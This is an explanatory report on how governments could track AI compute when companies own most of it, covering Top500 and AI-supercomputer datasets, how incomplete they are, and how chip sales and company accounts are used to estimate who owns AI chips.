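# Whether governments can monitor AI compute when private companies control most of it

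## Compute, its owners and what a government would need to know

Compute is the computing power that companies, universities and governments use to train and run AI systems. It is one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms, and the only physical one. Datasets and code are easy to copy, but compute sits in large buildings, draws megawatts of electricity and depends on chips from a few firms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments could therefore detect and count compute far more easily than data or algorithms.

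AI compute has become harder to count. In 2019 the largest AI machines belonged to public laboratories, which described them in detail. By 2025 companies owned about 80% of the capacity that researchers could identify, and companies choose when to describe their machines. A government that wants to know who owns AI compute, who uses it and how fast it is growing now has to piece the answer together from company announcements, chip sales, electricity records, legal reports and export files.

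### Chips, machines and buildings

Training an AI model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor (a CPU) is slow at this. An AI chip has thousands of small cores that work on the multiplication in parallel, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts the gain in speed at several orders of magnitude. The best-known AI chips are Nvidia's GPUs, a type originally developed for drawing graphics. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and Amazon has one named Trainium. Nvidia designs a chip, a factory (usually TSMC's, in Taiwan) makes it, and a firm such as Dell builds it into a server before it reaches the company that will use it. Companies record each of these steps in their accounts, sometimes months before the chip is running.

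An AI supercomputer is a large group of these chips on one campus, linked fast enough to train a large model together. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiles public data on about 500 such systems. Because the machines grow so quickly, the threshold for inclusion is relative, and a system counts if it has at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of its day. The leader in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, which had 200,000 Nvidia chips, needed about 300 megawatts of power and contained an estimated $7 billion of hardware.

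A data center is the building that houses the computing equipment, along with its power supply and cooling. Some companies own a data center and fill it with their own equipment. In other data centers, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistics agency, a specialist operator provides the space, power and cooling, and tenants install their own servers. The company that applied for planning permission may therefore own none of the chips on the site.

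### Units, and one worked example

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation and is used as a unit for the amount of computing. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures a machine's speed.

An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip when it launched in 2023, has a rated speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. No chip keeps up its rated speed through a real training run, since it spends part of the time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Pilz and colleagues assume that training achieves 40% of the rated speed on average. Take a company that has 100,000 H100s and wants to spend 10²⁶ FLOP on training a model, a size at which some AI laws begin to apply:

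- Speed: 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s
- Time: 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The same run would take 39 days at 30% utilization and just under 12 at an unattainable 100%. An official who knows how many chips a company has can therefore work out the most training it could have done in a given period. The official can't tell from the chip count alone whether the company trained anything, because the chips may have been used for inference instead.

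Training makes a model, and inference runs the finished model for its users. A single chatbot answer takes very little computing compared with a training run, but millions of people ask for answers all day. *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and the rest for research and training. The same chips can do both jobs, so a government cannot tell from a count of chips which job they are doing.

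Chips also differ from one another, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI divides a chip's rated speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100, which makes Google's TPUv7 equal to roughly 2.3 H100e. The unit is useful, but it ignores memory and networking, and the choice of number format can change the result considerably. In the data that Pilz and colleagues collected, American AI supercomputers had a little under five times the capacity of Chinese ones in March 2025, measured by total 16-bit speed. For the same machines, the ratio is nearly eight in H100e, which is based on the lowest-precision format each system's chips support.

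### Three questions about the same chips

Who owns compute, who uses it and how fast the total is growing are separate questions, but people often combine them when they ask how much compute a country or company "has".

The hyperscalers, the largest data center companies, own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that build the most capable models, own very little because they rent nearly all the compute they use. Yet OpenAI alone used perhaps 10% to 15% of the compute then in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Google owned about a quarter of the world total, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, probably had the use of less than half of that. The rest went to cloud customers and Google's other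 products.

The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's roughly quadrupled. If both rates held for three years, a government that used the world rate to estimate OpenAI's compute would get a figure less than half the true one. The world total also depends on whether chips are counted when they are sold or when they start running. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation, about 16 million of those were running, and if it takes six months, about 12 million.

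The seller, owner and user of AI chips can be different companies with ties to different countries, as a case in Malaysia shows. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in March 2026 that Aolani Cloud had been leasing servers with H100 chips in Malaysia to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, since February 2025. Nvidia, an American company, sold the chips. Aolani, which owns them, has a holding company in the Cayman Islands and a Singapore venture firm among its investors. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* describes a planned expansion under the same kind of arrangement, with about $2.5 billion of newer chips. Nvidia said the arrangement was legal under the export rules of the time. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US has since moved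 to restrict such remote use.

A count by territory would put a chip like that in Malaysia. A count by owner would put it with a small cloud company, probably in the row for "other", and a count by user would put it with a Chinese developer. Epoch AI's figure for Chinese-owned chips leaves it out because that figure excludes compute that Chinese companies rent from others. All of these entries would be correct, but it would be a mistake to infer from the ownership figure how much compute ByteDance can train on.

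The company using the chips can also change while their location and owner stay the same. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of the first Colossus data center, around 300,000 H100e, from xAI, a competitor.

### Why companies disclose less than laboratories did

Public laboratories have reason to publish details of their supercomputers. They have to account for taxpayers' money, and outside scientists need to know what a machine can do before they apply for time on it. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the leading AI supercomputer of 2019. Outsiders know that it had 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips, drew 13 megawatts and cost about $200 million in today's money. When Amazon described its cloud clusters in 2020, it said only that each had "more than 4,000" chips.

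Companies have reasons not to disclose how much compute they own. The Top500 list, for decades the standard register of large computers, relies on voluntary entries. To enter, an owner has to run a set test, and an expensive machine and its engineers earn nothing during the test. The result also shows competitors how large the machine is. Pilz and colleagues point out that companies sometimes want attention, above all from investors, so they announce a record-breaking system but do not disclose the number and size of their others. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022, presumably to avoid American scrutiny and sanctions.

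Cloud companies publish some information about their computing power because customers need to know what they can rent. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) used the websites of six large cloud providers to map 187 "cloud regions" (clusters of data centers near a named city) and the kinds of Nvidia chip each one offered. They also asked ten experts, three of them from the cloud companies, how many chips each region had. None would or could give a number, and the companies treat such figures as highly confidential.

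Two studies appear to disagree about whether companies or governments are more open about their compute. *The geography of AI compute*, from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, describes commercial cloud compute as more transparent than government-funded facilities. Pilz and colleagues found governments much more open than companies. The difference may come from what each study set out to measure. The OECD method records which chip types a cloud provider offers and where, and a sales website is an excellent source for that. Pilz and colleagues wanted to know how big the machines are, which is seldom listed on a sales website.

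### What a government can learn and the public cannot

Grid operators have to plan for single campuses that draw as much power as a city, and industry ministries want to know whether domestic firms and researchers can get enough compute. Export officials need to know where restricted chips end up, and safety regulators need to know which developers can train models large enough to fall under their rules.

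For all of these purposes, a government has a large advantage over the public. It can legally require companies to report, and it already holds tax, customs and energy records that outside researchers cannot see. The UK's energy ministry, for example, matched electricity meters to individual data centers. It estimated that they consumed about 4.5 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 41% more than in 2020. Outsiders can see only the total, not the data from individual meters. But the estimate left out data centers that companies run purely for themselves, and meter readings do not distinguish AI from other computing.

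Records that one government office keeps for its own purposes do not help much with another office's questions. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) collects investment figures from British businesses but cannot say how much they invest in data centers. It classifies each business by its main activity, so if a property company owns a data center, the spending is counted under real estate. DSIT (2025), the UK's science and technology ministry, relied on modeling by the consultancy McKinsey for projections of the country's compute supply and demand. The UK does not seem to be unusual. The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* found that no country had data on its national AI compute capacity, and the organization's later work describes countries that treat compute as a strategic asset without tracking it systematically.

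Governments can also buy this information from firms such as SemiAnalysis and Omdia, which sell databases of data centers and chip shipments. A ministry that does so can know more than an ordinary citizen without using any legal power. However, it has to take the numbers largely on trust, because the sellers usually do not disclose their sources and methods.

### Where the companies have their headquarters

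A government's authority over compute depends on which part of the business is inside its borders. If a data center is on its territory, the government can inspect it and enforce its own rules there. Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that countries with data centers are better placed to govern AI than countries without them. But a state can also claim authority over its own companies when they act abroad, and for compute this may matter as much as authority over the data center's location.

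Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, used public information to try to identify the operators of 775 data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated only 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of total investment. Among projects with a reported AI purpose, the American share of investment was 56%. These figures are only a rough guide to who controls compute, because most projects did not publish their chip numbers and the researchers used investment as a proxy. They also could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment, so the American share could well be higher.

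Both the US and China have laws that oblige their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. Those laws cover the contents of servers, and a demand for an inventory of chips might need a different legal basis. Richardson and colleagues also warn that control depends on enforcement and on whether the company cooperates, not just on a legal claim. Still, the US government can question the head offices that run most of the hyperscalers' worldwide business, while a country that only hosts their data centers has to start with the local subsidiary. Few countries have both the data centers and the companies that operate them. A study described in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* counted only the US, China and a handful of European states.

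The Malaysian servers show how the information needed to monitor compute can be split among governments. Malaysia can inspect the building and read its electricity meter. The US can ask Nvidia about the sale, and China can ask ByteDance what it runs on the chips. Each government would need help from another, or from Aolani, to get all of this information.

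## Counts of publicly announced AI supercomputers

The most direct way to count AI compute is to collect what owners have published about their machines. The Top500 list has done this for supercomputers in general since 1993, and Pilz and colleagues did it for AI supercomputers in 2025. Neither count can include machines their owners haven't disclosed, and some owners disclose far more than others, so both the totals and the proportions are distorted.

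### The Top500 list

The Top500 ranks the fastest supercomputers whose owners have submitted results, and it comes out every June and November. Its test, LINPACK, measures how fast a machine solves a very large set of linear equations. The test requires 64-bit numbers, which are accurate to about 16 decimal digits. Many scientific simulations need that precision, but AI models need much less. Developers now train them mostly with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers because AI chips process such numbers many times faster.

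A high rank is therefore weak evidence that a machine is good for AI. Pilz and colleagues compare Eagle, a Microsoft machine with Nvidia H100 chips, with Fugaku, a Japanese research machine with no AI chips. Eagle is only about 1.3 times as fast as Fugaku on LINPACK, but nearly seven times as fast at 8-bit calculations.

The list also has very few of the companies' machines. In the top ten of TOP500's June 2026 table, a cloud company owns only one machine, Eagle. Eni, an Italian energy company, owns two, and public research institutions own the other seven. xAI's Colossus is not listed. Eagle's speed implies that it has about 14,500 H100s, while Colossus had 200,000 chips of the same generation in March 2025. If LINPACK speed rose in proportion to the number of chips, Colossus would reach about 7.7 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ operations per second), three and a half times the score of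 the machine in first place. Very large machines lose some efficiency on the test, but probably not enough to put Colossus below first place.

Coverage of China has shrunk too. In late 2019 the TOP500 list had 227 Chinese systems and 118 American ones, according to CDRinfo, a technology news site. By the time Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022, announcements of new supercomputers had frequently led to American sanctions. The US had put the manufacturers Sugon and Phytium, along with several national supercomputing centers, on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organizations it names. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) said China was still known to have several exascale-class machines missing from the ranking.

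China returned to the top of the TOP500 list in June 2026. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) describes a previously unlisted machine in Shenzhen that scored 2.2 exaflop/s. But LineShine runs entirely on CPUs, and it came fourth on a version of the test that allows lower-precision arithmetic, with less than half the speed of El Capitan, the American machine it had displaced. Weng (2026) explains in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* that the Shenzhen center could not use American GPUs because of export controls. LineShine's first place is therefore weak evidence of how many AI chips China has.

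LineShine does not seem to mark a return to regular reporting either. TOP500's November 2026 announcement mentions no other large Chinese machine. ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026) singled out one new entry, a China Telecom cloud system that uses Chinese accelerators. But the number of Chinese systems fell from 30 in June (Institute of Physics Belgrade, *TOP500 June 2026*, 2026) to 18 in November (Xinhua, *全球超算500强新榜单发布 中国超算蝉联榜首*, 2026). Only 27 machines were new in November, and each replaced an old one. If both counts are right, about half of the machines that dropped out were Chinese.

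Those 27 new entries were the fewest in the list's history. The combined speed of all 500 machines rose by 4.4% in six months, ServerNews reports, whereas the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. Weng cites the list organizers' view that more and more new hardware is going into large AI clusters, most of which never appear in the ranking. An official who relied on the Top500 to track AI compute would greatly underestimate its growth.

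### How Pilz and colleagues built their dataset

Pilz and colleagues searched for machines instead of waiting for owners to submit them. They ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", one 12-day window at a time, from January 2019 to March 2025, then searched country by country. The searches found more than 20,000 web pages, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, extracted machine names and chip counts from them. After removing duplicates, the researchers had about 2,500 possible machines, which they checked by hand.

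The researchers also drew on existing lists. Top500 entries usually give the number of accelerator cores, so the researchers could divide by the cores per chip to find how many chips a machine had. Epoch AI's database of notable AI models supplied more machines, and two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong. The paper does not describe how the analysts searched, because some Chinese websites cited in earlier public reports later lost the information or began to serve malware, and the researchers did not want to lose their sources in the same way.

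The full dataset had 825 entries. The researchers excluded planned machines, likely duplicates, doubtful reports, machines below the size threshold and entries that might describe more than one site. This left 470 machines, 389 of which started operating in 2019 or later. The size threshold, which rises with the leading machine, was below 1,000 H100e until August 2024 and had reached 2,000 by March 2025.

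Much of the detail is uncertain even for machines in the dataset. The researchers usually took the date of the first public report as the date a machine began operating, which they think is a few weeks to a few months late. Owners had reported the power needs of only 15% of the machines, and the researchers estimated the rest from the number and type of chips. Nine in ten of their cost estimates should be within a factor of three of the true figure. Chinese announcements were particularly difficult to use because some gave only the number of server racks, or a total for a zone containing several data centers.

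### Growth of the leading machines

Pilz and colleagues measured growth in the 57 machines that were among the world's ten fastest when they started up. The 16-bit speed of these machines rose 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to early 2025 (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 2.7), doubling every nine months. The growth came about equally from the number of chips per machine and the speed per chip, which each rose 1.6-fold a year. Hardware cost and power needs both roughly doubled every year. The speed of the top machine on the Top500 list grew more slowly, at 1.45-fold a year between 1994 and 2023.

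The leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, while the leading public ones grew 1.9-fold. By March 2025, the largest known public machine, El Capitan, was 22% as fast as Colossus. This is partly because governments spend less. Their most expensive machines cost around $600 million each, less than a tenth as much as the hardware in Colossus.

The 2.5-fold rate depends heavily on when the count begins. Summit, the leading machine in January 2019, had a 16-bit speed of about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and Colossus reached 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in March 2025. That is a 57-fold increase in a little over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. At 2.5-fold a year, the increase would have been nearly 300-fold. The rates differ because the regression includes only machines that started up from 2019 onward, and the first of these were much smaller than Summit, which was already running. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge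 that several machines from 2017 and 2018 lie well above their trend line. They do not know whether these machines were exceptional or whether the search missed others from the early years. The 2.5-fold figure describes how fast new top-ten machines grew, so it does not describe how fast the leading machine's speed grew over the whole period.

The speed of the leading supercomputer rises in jumps. In June 2024, the leading machine in the data was one of Meta's, with about 25,000 H100s. Nine months later it was Colossus, with eight times as many chips. A government that reviewed the evidence once a year could have underestimated the leading machine by a factor of about eight shortly before its next review.

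Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned AI supercomputers were about ten times as fast as the largest known training runs required. The size of a company's biggest supercomputer therefore gives only a loose upper limit on the size of the model the company is training.

### Who owned the machines

To compare sectors, Pilz and colleagues added up the speed of all the machines in the dataset. They counted a machine as private if a company owned it and as public if a government or university did. A third category covered machines with owners from both sectors, as well as private projects that got more than a quarter of their funding from a government.

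Companies' share of the total rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. Companies also built many more machines, because they had to serve users as well as train models. A government typically builds a few systems for research, but a large technology company may build dozens.

These are shares of the machines the researchers found. In the headline statement of their summary for Epoch AI's website, Pilz, Rahman and colleagues write that companies own 80% of "all AI supercomputers", and they add only further down that the figure applies to the dataset. The difference is important because they found only a small part of the total.

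### How much the dataset misses

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers between 10% and 20% of all existing AI supercomputer capacity. They tested this estimate in several ways, including comparing the number of chips in the dataset with public estimates of how many had been made, and comparing each company's chips in the dataset with estimates of what it owned or had bought by the end of 2024.

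| Chips | Public estimate | In the dataset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200, all owners | 2.5–4.5 million | 830,000 | 18–33% |
| Nvidia A100, all owners | 1.5–3 million | 234,000 | 8–16% |
| AMD MI300, all owners | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
| Google TPUs | over 4 million | 95,000 | under 4% |
| Nvidia H20 (made for China) | 1 million | none | 0% |
| Meta's H100s | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% |
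| Microsoft's H100s | 475,000–855,000 | 118,000 | 14–25% |
| Google's H100s | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% |
| ByteDance's H100-generation chips | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% |
| Apple's H100s | 180,000 | none | 0% |

The paper puts coverage of H100s at 20% to 37%, but its own counts work out to 18% to 33%. The public estimates are also rough. The TPU estimate assumes that Google made two million in each of 2023 and 2024, and the Microsoft estimate starts from the company's likely share of Nvidia's revenue. These problems don't affect the main result, that coverage varies enormously from one owner to another.

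The dataset covered between 10% and 20% of the 16-bit speed that the market research firm IDC independently estimated for China in each year from 2020 to 2024, so coverage of the country as a whole was no worse than elsewhere. This is surprising given how few chips the researchers found for individual Chinese companies. Part of the explanation is that many Chinese announcements give a machine's speed without naming its chips, so the machine counts toward the national total but not toward any row of the table.

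The last test matters most to a government monitoring frontier developers. Pilz and colleagues took the 25 largest known training runs and looked for the machine used for each. They found a plausible match for about half and official confirmation for only a third. In a few cases, including Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, they knew of the machine only because the developer had described the training run. They found no machine for OpenAI's GPT-4o or for any of Anthropic's three Claude models. The search therefore missed about half of the machines that trained the largest models of the time.

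### Why some owners are nearly invisible

The differences in the table follow the owners' commercial interests fairly closely. Nvidia and AMD sell chips to many customers, and a successful project is good advertising for the chip. Google kept almost all its TPUs for its own data centers in those years, so it gained little by describing more than a few of them. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also had little to gain from describing the chips they designed for their own use, and the researchers found hardly any of those.

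Companies that announce only their record-breaking supercomputers leave out the medium-sized ones, which may contain most of their chips. Chinese owners who obtained chips illegally have another reason not to announce their machines.

Some of the gaps come from the method. The automated searches named the V100, A100 and H100, which may have raised coverage of those Nvidia chips a little, and they could easily miss announcements in languages other than English or Chinese. The dataset also includes only machines on a single campus. In 2023 Amazon announced clusters of up to 20,000 H100s but did not make clear whether all the chips were on one site, so the dataset omits them. The paper gives Amazon's coverage as 10% in its text but 0% in its table.

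### Correcting the private share

Because governments are more open than companies, the dataset probably has a larger fraction of the public machines. This makes the private share look too small, and a simple calculation shows by how much. Suppose that the dataset captures 12% of company compute and 50% of public compute. The first number is in line with the coverage tests. The second is an assumption, because Pilz and colleagues did not measure coverage of public machines separately. Out of every 100 units of compute in the dataset in 2025, companies owned about 80, and for simplicity the other 20 can all count as public:

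- True company compute: 80 ÷ 0.12 = 667 units
- True public compute: 20 ÷ 0.50 = 40 units
- True private share: 667 ÷ (667 + 40) = 94%

On these assumptions, the dataset would contain 100 of 707 units, or 14% of all compute, which fits the researchers' estimate of 10% to 20%. The private share depends only on the ratio between the two sectors' coverage rates. If the dataset captured both sectors equally well, the private share would be 80%. If it captured every public machine, the share would be 97%. Large secret government machines, like those China apparently kept off the Top500, would lower the private share.

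The same correction has a bigger effect on the early years. In 2019 companies owned about 40 of every 100 units in the dataset. Dividing by the same coverage rates gives 333 units for companies and 120 for the public sector, a private share of 74%. Companies may have owned most AI compute even when the largest known machines were in government laboratories. Nobody knows whether the 2025 coverage rates also held in 2019, but the dataset can't rule out a private majority in that year.

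Incomplete coverage is a much less plausible explanation for the shift toward companies. The ratio of private to public compute in the dataset rose sixfold, from 40:60 to 80:20. For changes in coverage alone to produce that rise, coverage of company machines would have to have improved sixfold relative to coverage of public ones. Companies did not become nearly that much more open, so the direction of the trend is reliable, though the exact shares are uncertain.

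The estimate of growth among the leading machines is also fairly reliable, because companies like to announce machines of this kind. But its narrow confidence interval reflects only the scatter among the machines the researchers found and doesn't account for those they missed. The search for the machines behind large training runs suggests that they missed many.

The dataset is unreliable for comparing companies. It shows Meta with 18 times as many H100s as Google, while the public estimates in the table give Meta about twice as many, and Google also had millions of TPUs. For this reason, Pilz and colleagues chose not to analyze individual companies or types of chip. They do report shares by country, relying on their check against IDC's figures. But they warn that adding a single machine can noticeably change the distribution, and Colossus alone made up almost a quarter of the American total.

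### Additions since the paper

In a shorter version of the paper for a summer 2025 workshop, Pilz and colleagues kept the main results and put the public share that year at 20%. Epoch AI has since published the dataset as an online table and added machines that companies and governments announced after the paper came out.

Several of the additions are planned systems that are much larger. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, xAI's second data center in Memphis, to have 550,000 chips. Their compute would equal about 1.4 million H100e, seven times that of the first Colossus in March 2025. A 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the American and Emirati governments announced in May 2025, is listed at 20 million H100e for 2030. That is about as much compute as chip companies had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

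The evidence for such entries differs from the evidence for Summit or Eagle. For many planned sites, companies have announced the electrical power but not the number of chips, so Epoch AI has to estimate the number of chips from the power. For example, it lists a planned 300-megawatt data center in New Jersey as 150,000 Nvidia chips based on the power alone. For Abu Dhabi, it also had to guess how much computing a chip will do per watt in 2030, and it describes the result as "a very rough estimate" in its note on the entry. Epoch AI also grades each entry for certainty, and it gives the grade "Unlikely" to a rumored $200 billion Meta campus, which is also listed at 20 million H100e.

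## Estimates of ownership from chip sales and company accounts

A company can keep a data center out of the news, but it still has to get its chips from one of a few sources. Nvidia has sold more than 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's own chips make up most of the rest. An analyst who tracks chips has about half a dozen companies to study, rather than thousands of data centers to find. Most of these companies have to publish accounts, which include their sales even if the buyers never announce anything.

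Starting from chip sellers gives much better coverage than searching for individual machines. Pilz and colleagues searched for machines and found 10% to 20% of existing capacity. Epoch AI used sellers for its Chip Sales dataset, released in January 2026, and believes it omits less than 10% of the world's stock of chips. In April it added Chip Owners, which divides the chips among the companies that hold them. But neither dataset shows where the chips are, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists their location by country as outside the project's scope.

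### From revenue to chips

Nvidia does not regularly publish the number of AI chips it sells, but it publishes its revenue from "compute", which covers the chips and some of the hardware around them. *Segment Information*, a note to Nvidia's accounts, puts this revenue at $162.4 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the Chip Sales dataset explains how to turn such a revenue figure into a number of chips. Epoch subtracts 1% to 5% for software and cloud services, splits the rest among Nvidia's chip models using what Nvidia's executives tell investors each quarter, and divides each model's revenue by its average price.

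The prices are the weak point, because Nvidia's customers negotiate them privately. Epoch AI collects media reports and analysts' estimates and settles on a range, such as $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or its successor, the H200, in 2024. The result is sensitive to the choice. By Epoch AI's reckoning, Nvidia had earned about $126 billion from these two chips by October 2025:

- At $30,000 each: 4.2 million chips
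- At $25,000 each: 5.0 million chips

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave figures that allow a rare check of Epoch AI's model. He said that, outside China, the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and the equivalent of 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell. The model's figures were 4.3 million and 2.54 million, so its total was only about 2% too low. A Blackwell chip counts for about 2.5 H100e, so the shortfall in computing power is about 7%. The check isn't fully independent, because Epoch AI had adjusted its H100 prices partly to fit Huang's figures.

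The last step is to convert the chips into H100 equivalents, which makes a large difference to growth rates. Nvidia's compute revenue rose by 59% in the year to January 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power Nvidia shipped almost tripled over roughly the same period, because newer chips do more work per dollar. A ministry that used revenue growth to measure compute growth would greatly underestimate it.

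Nvidia's sales have continued to rise quickly. Its data center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. Vera Rubin, its newest generation of hardware, generated $20 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Analysts still need a price for Vera Rubin to calculate how many chips that was.

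Some other sellers' accounts are less helpful than Nvidia's, and some are more helpful. AMD reports its AI chips together with its ordinary processors, so Epoch AI could only narrow AMD's AI chip revenue for the second quarter of 2025 to between $0.8 billion and $1.3 billion. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer listed in Shanghai, publishes the number of units it sells. Epoch AI could work out from Cambricon's annual report that the company sold about 110,000 AI chips in 2025.

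Epoch AI relies on outside analysts to estimate the 2025 total for Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, at about 800,000 chips. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000. The department may have counted only chips made entirely within China, but the gap suggests that official estimates are not necessarily better than private ones.

### Chips that companies design for themselves

Until 2026, Google kept all its TPUs and rented some of them out, so it had no TPU sales to report. But it buys the finished chips from Broadcom, a listed company that turns Google's designs into products, and Epoch AI works from Broadcom's revenue instead. For 2025 the calculation runs roughly as follows:

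- Broadcom's revenue from AI hardware: $20 billion
- Part from custom AI chips, at 65%: $13 billion
- Google's part of that, at about 90%: $12 billion

Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU by adding up what it costs to make, including the silicon, memory and packaging, and allowing for Broadcom's profit margin of about 60%. A TPUv7 costs around $5,000 to make, so Google probably pays about $12,000. Each step adds uncertainty. One research firm put the TPUv7's price at $8,000, at which the same money would buy 50% more chips.

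Amazon's Trainium chips are harder still to count. Amazon owns the firm that designs them, and its outside partners earn too little from the work for their accounts to help much. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated from satellite images and reports about two large data centers that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later, Amazon told investors that the number was 1.4 million, and Epoch AI, whose estimate had been 1.8 times as high, adopted Amazon's figure.

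The bank Morgan Stanley came much closer in February 2025, when it used the chip-packaging capacity that TSMC had set aside for Amazon to forecast production of 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Adding the roughly 300,000 that Epoch AI assigns to 2024 gives 1.4 million. One match could be luck, but the approach makes sense because even chips that are never sold have to be manufactured. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its work on chip components describes estimates of the supply of silicon wafers, packaging and memory, based partly on TSMC's revenue. A government that could see TSMC's order book would not need to estimate, and Taiwan's government is in the best position to ask for it.

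Epoch AI leaves out two other families of in-house chips, Meta's MTIA and Microsoft's Maia. Meta said in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of MTIA chips, though most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Microsoft has published little about its Maia chips.

Outside companies have also started to buy in-house chips. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs directly from Broadcom, and Epoch AI expects deliveries of about 600,000 TPUv7s in 2026, equivalent to about 1.4 million H100e. Analysts who still assume that Google owns every TPU would wrongly attribute these chips to Google.

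### From chips to owners

Most of the work in the Chip Owners dataset goes into dividing up Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for that dataset starts with Nvidia's own statements about its largest customers, which are easy to misread because the customer categories changed. In early 2025, Nvidia attributed about 50% of its data center revenue to "large cloud service providers", which Epoch AI takes to mean Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, it attributed slightly over 50% to "hyperscalers", a group that also includes Meta. Meta accounts for about 13% of the revenue, so the five companies' combined share had fallen from around 60% to perhaps 53%.

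Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to split the total among the five. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft provided 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through 2024 and Meta about 9%. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia AI chips that year and Meta 224,000. Epoch AI averages the two sources and converts them into shares of data center revenue, which gives 21% for Microsoft and 11% for Meta.

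Epoch AI then compares the results with the companies' capital spending, the money they put into buildings and equipment. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of its capital spending even as the company rapidly expanded its AI data centers. That is implausible, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share to about 13%. The comparison is much less useful for Google and Amazon, because Google also spends heavily on TPUs and Amazon also builds warehouses.

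The estimate also needs a small correction for price. Hyperscalers pay roughly 5% to 10% less per chip than other customers, so their share of the chips is larger than their share of the revenue. If they provide half the revenue and their discount is *d*, the number of chips they get per dollar, relative to the market average, is (1 − 0.5*d*) ÷ (1 − *d*). A 10% discount gives 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 6% more chips per dollar than the market average.

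This work is careful but depends heavily on estimates from a few research firms. Epoch AI says its figures are no substitute for the research those firms sell.

### The hyperscalers' share

Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. Google owned a quarter of the world total, or around 5 million H100 equivalents. TPUs made up almost 4 million of that, with a 90% interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world total.

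The hyperscalers' 71% share is about 14.2 million H100e out of a world total of about 20 million. If the true number of TPUs were at either end of Google's interval, the share would change by only about one percentage point, because the world total would change too. The omitted chips could change it more. If they made up as much as 10% of the true total, that total would be 22.2 million. The hyperscalers' share would then be about 74% if they owned all of the omitted chips and about 64% if they owned none. The lower figure is unlikely because some of the omitted chips are Meta's and Microsoft's own.

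Part of the rise in hyperscalers' share since early 2024 may come from a gap in the data. The dataset counts Nvidia's chips from 2022 but Google's TPUs only from 2023. The early totals therefore leave out some older TPUs, all of which belonged to Google, a hyperscaler, so the starting share looks too low.

Statements of the hyperscalers' share in 2026 have ranged from "over 60%" to "over 70%". A data error accounts for some of the difference. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the dataset had been counting Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other". Epoch AI corrected this on April 15, lowering the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. Dividing the hyperscalers' 14.2 million H100e by the uncorrected total of 21 million gives 68%.

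The correction can't be the whole explanation, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) had put the share at "over 70%" nine days earlier. Some of the lower figures may refer to a different quantity. For example, the hyperscalers own about 60% of Nvidia's chips, and their share of all chips was between 60% and 70% in early 2024.

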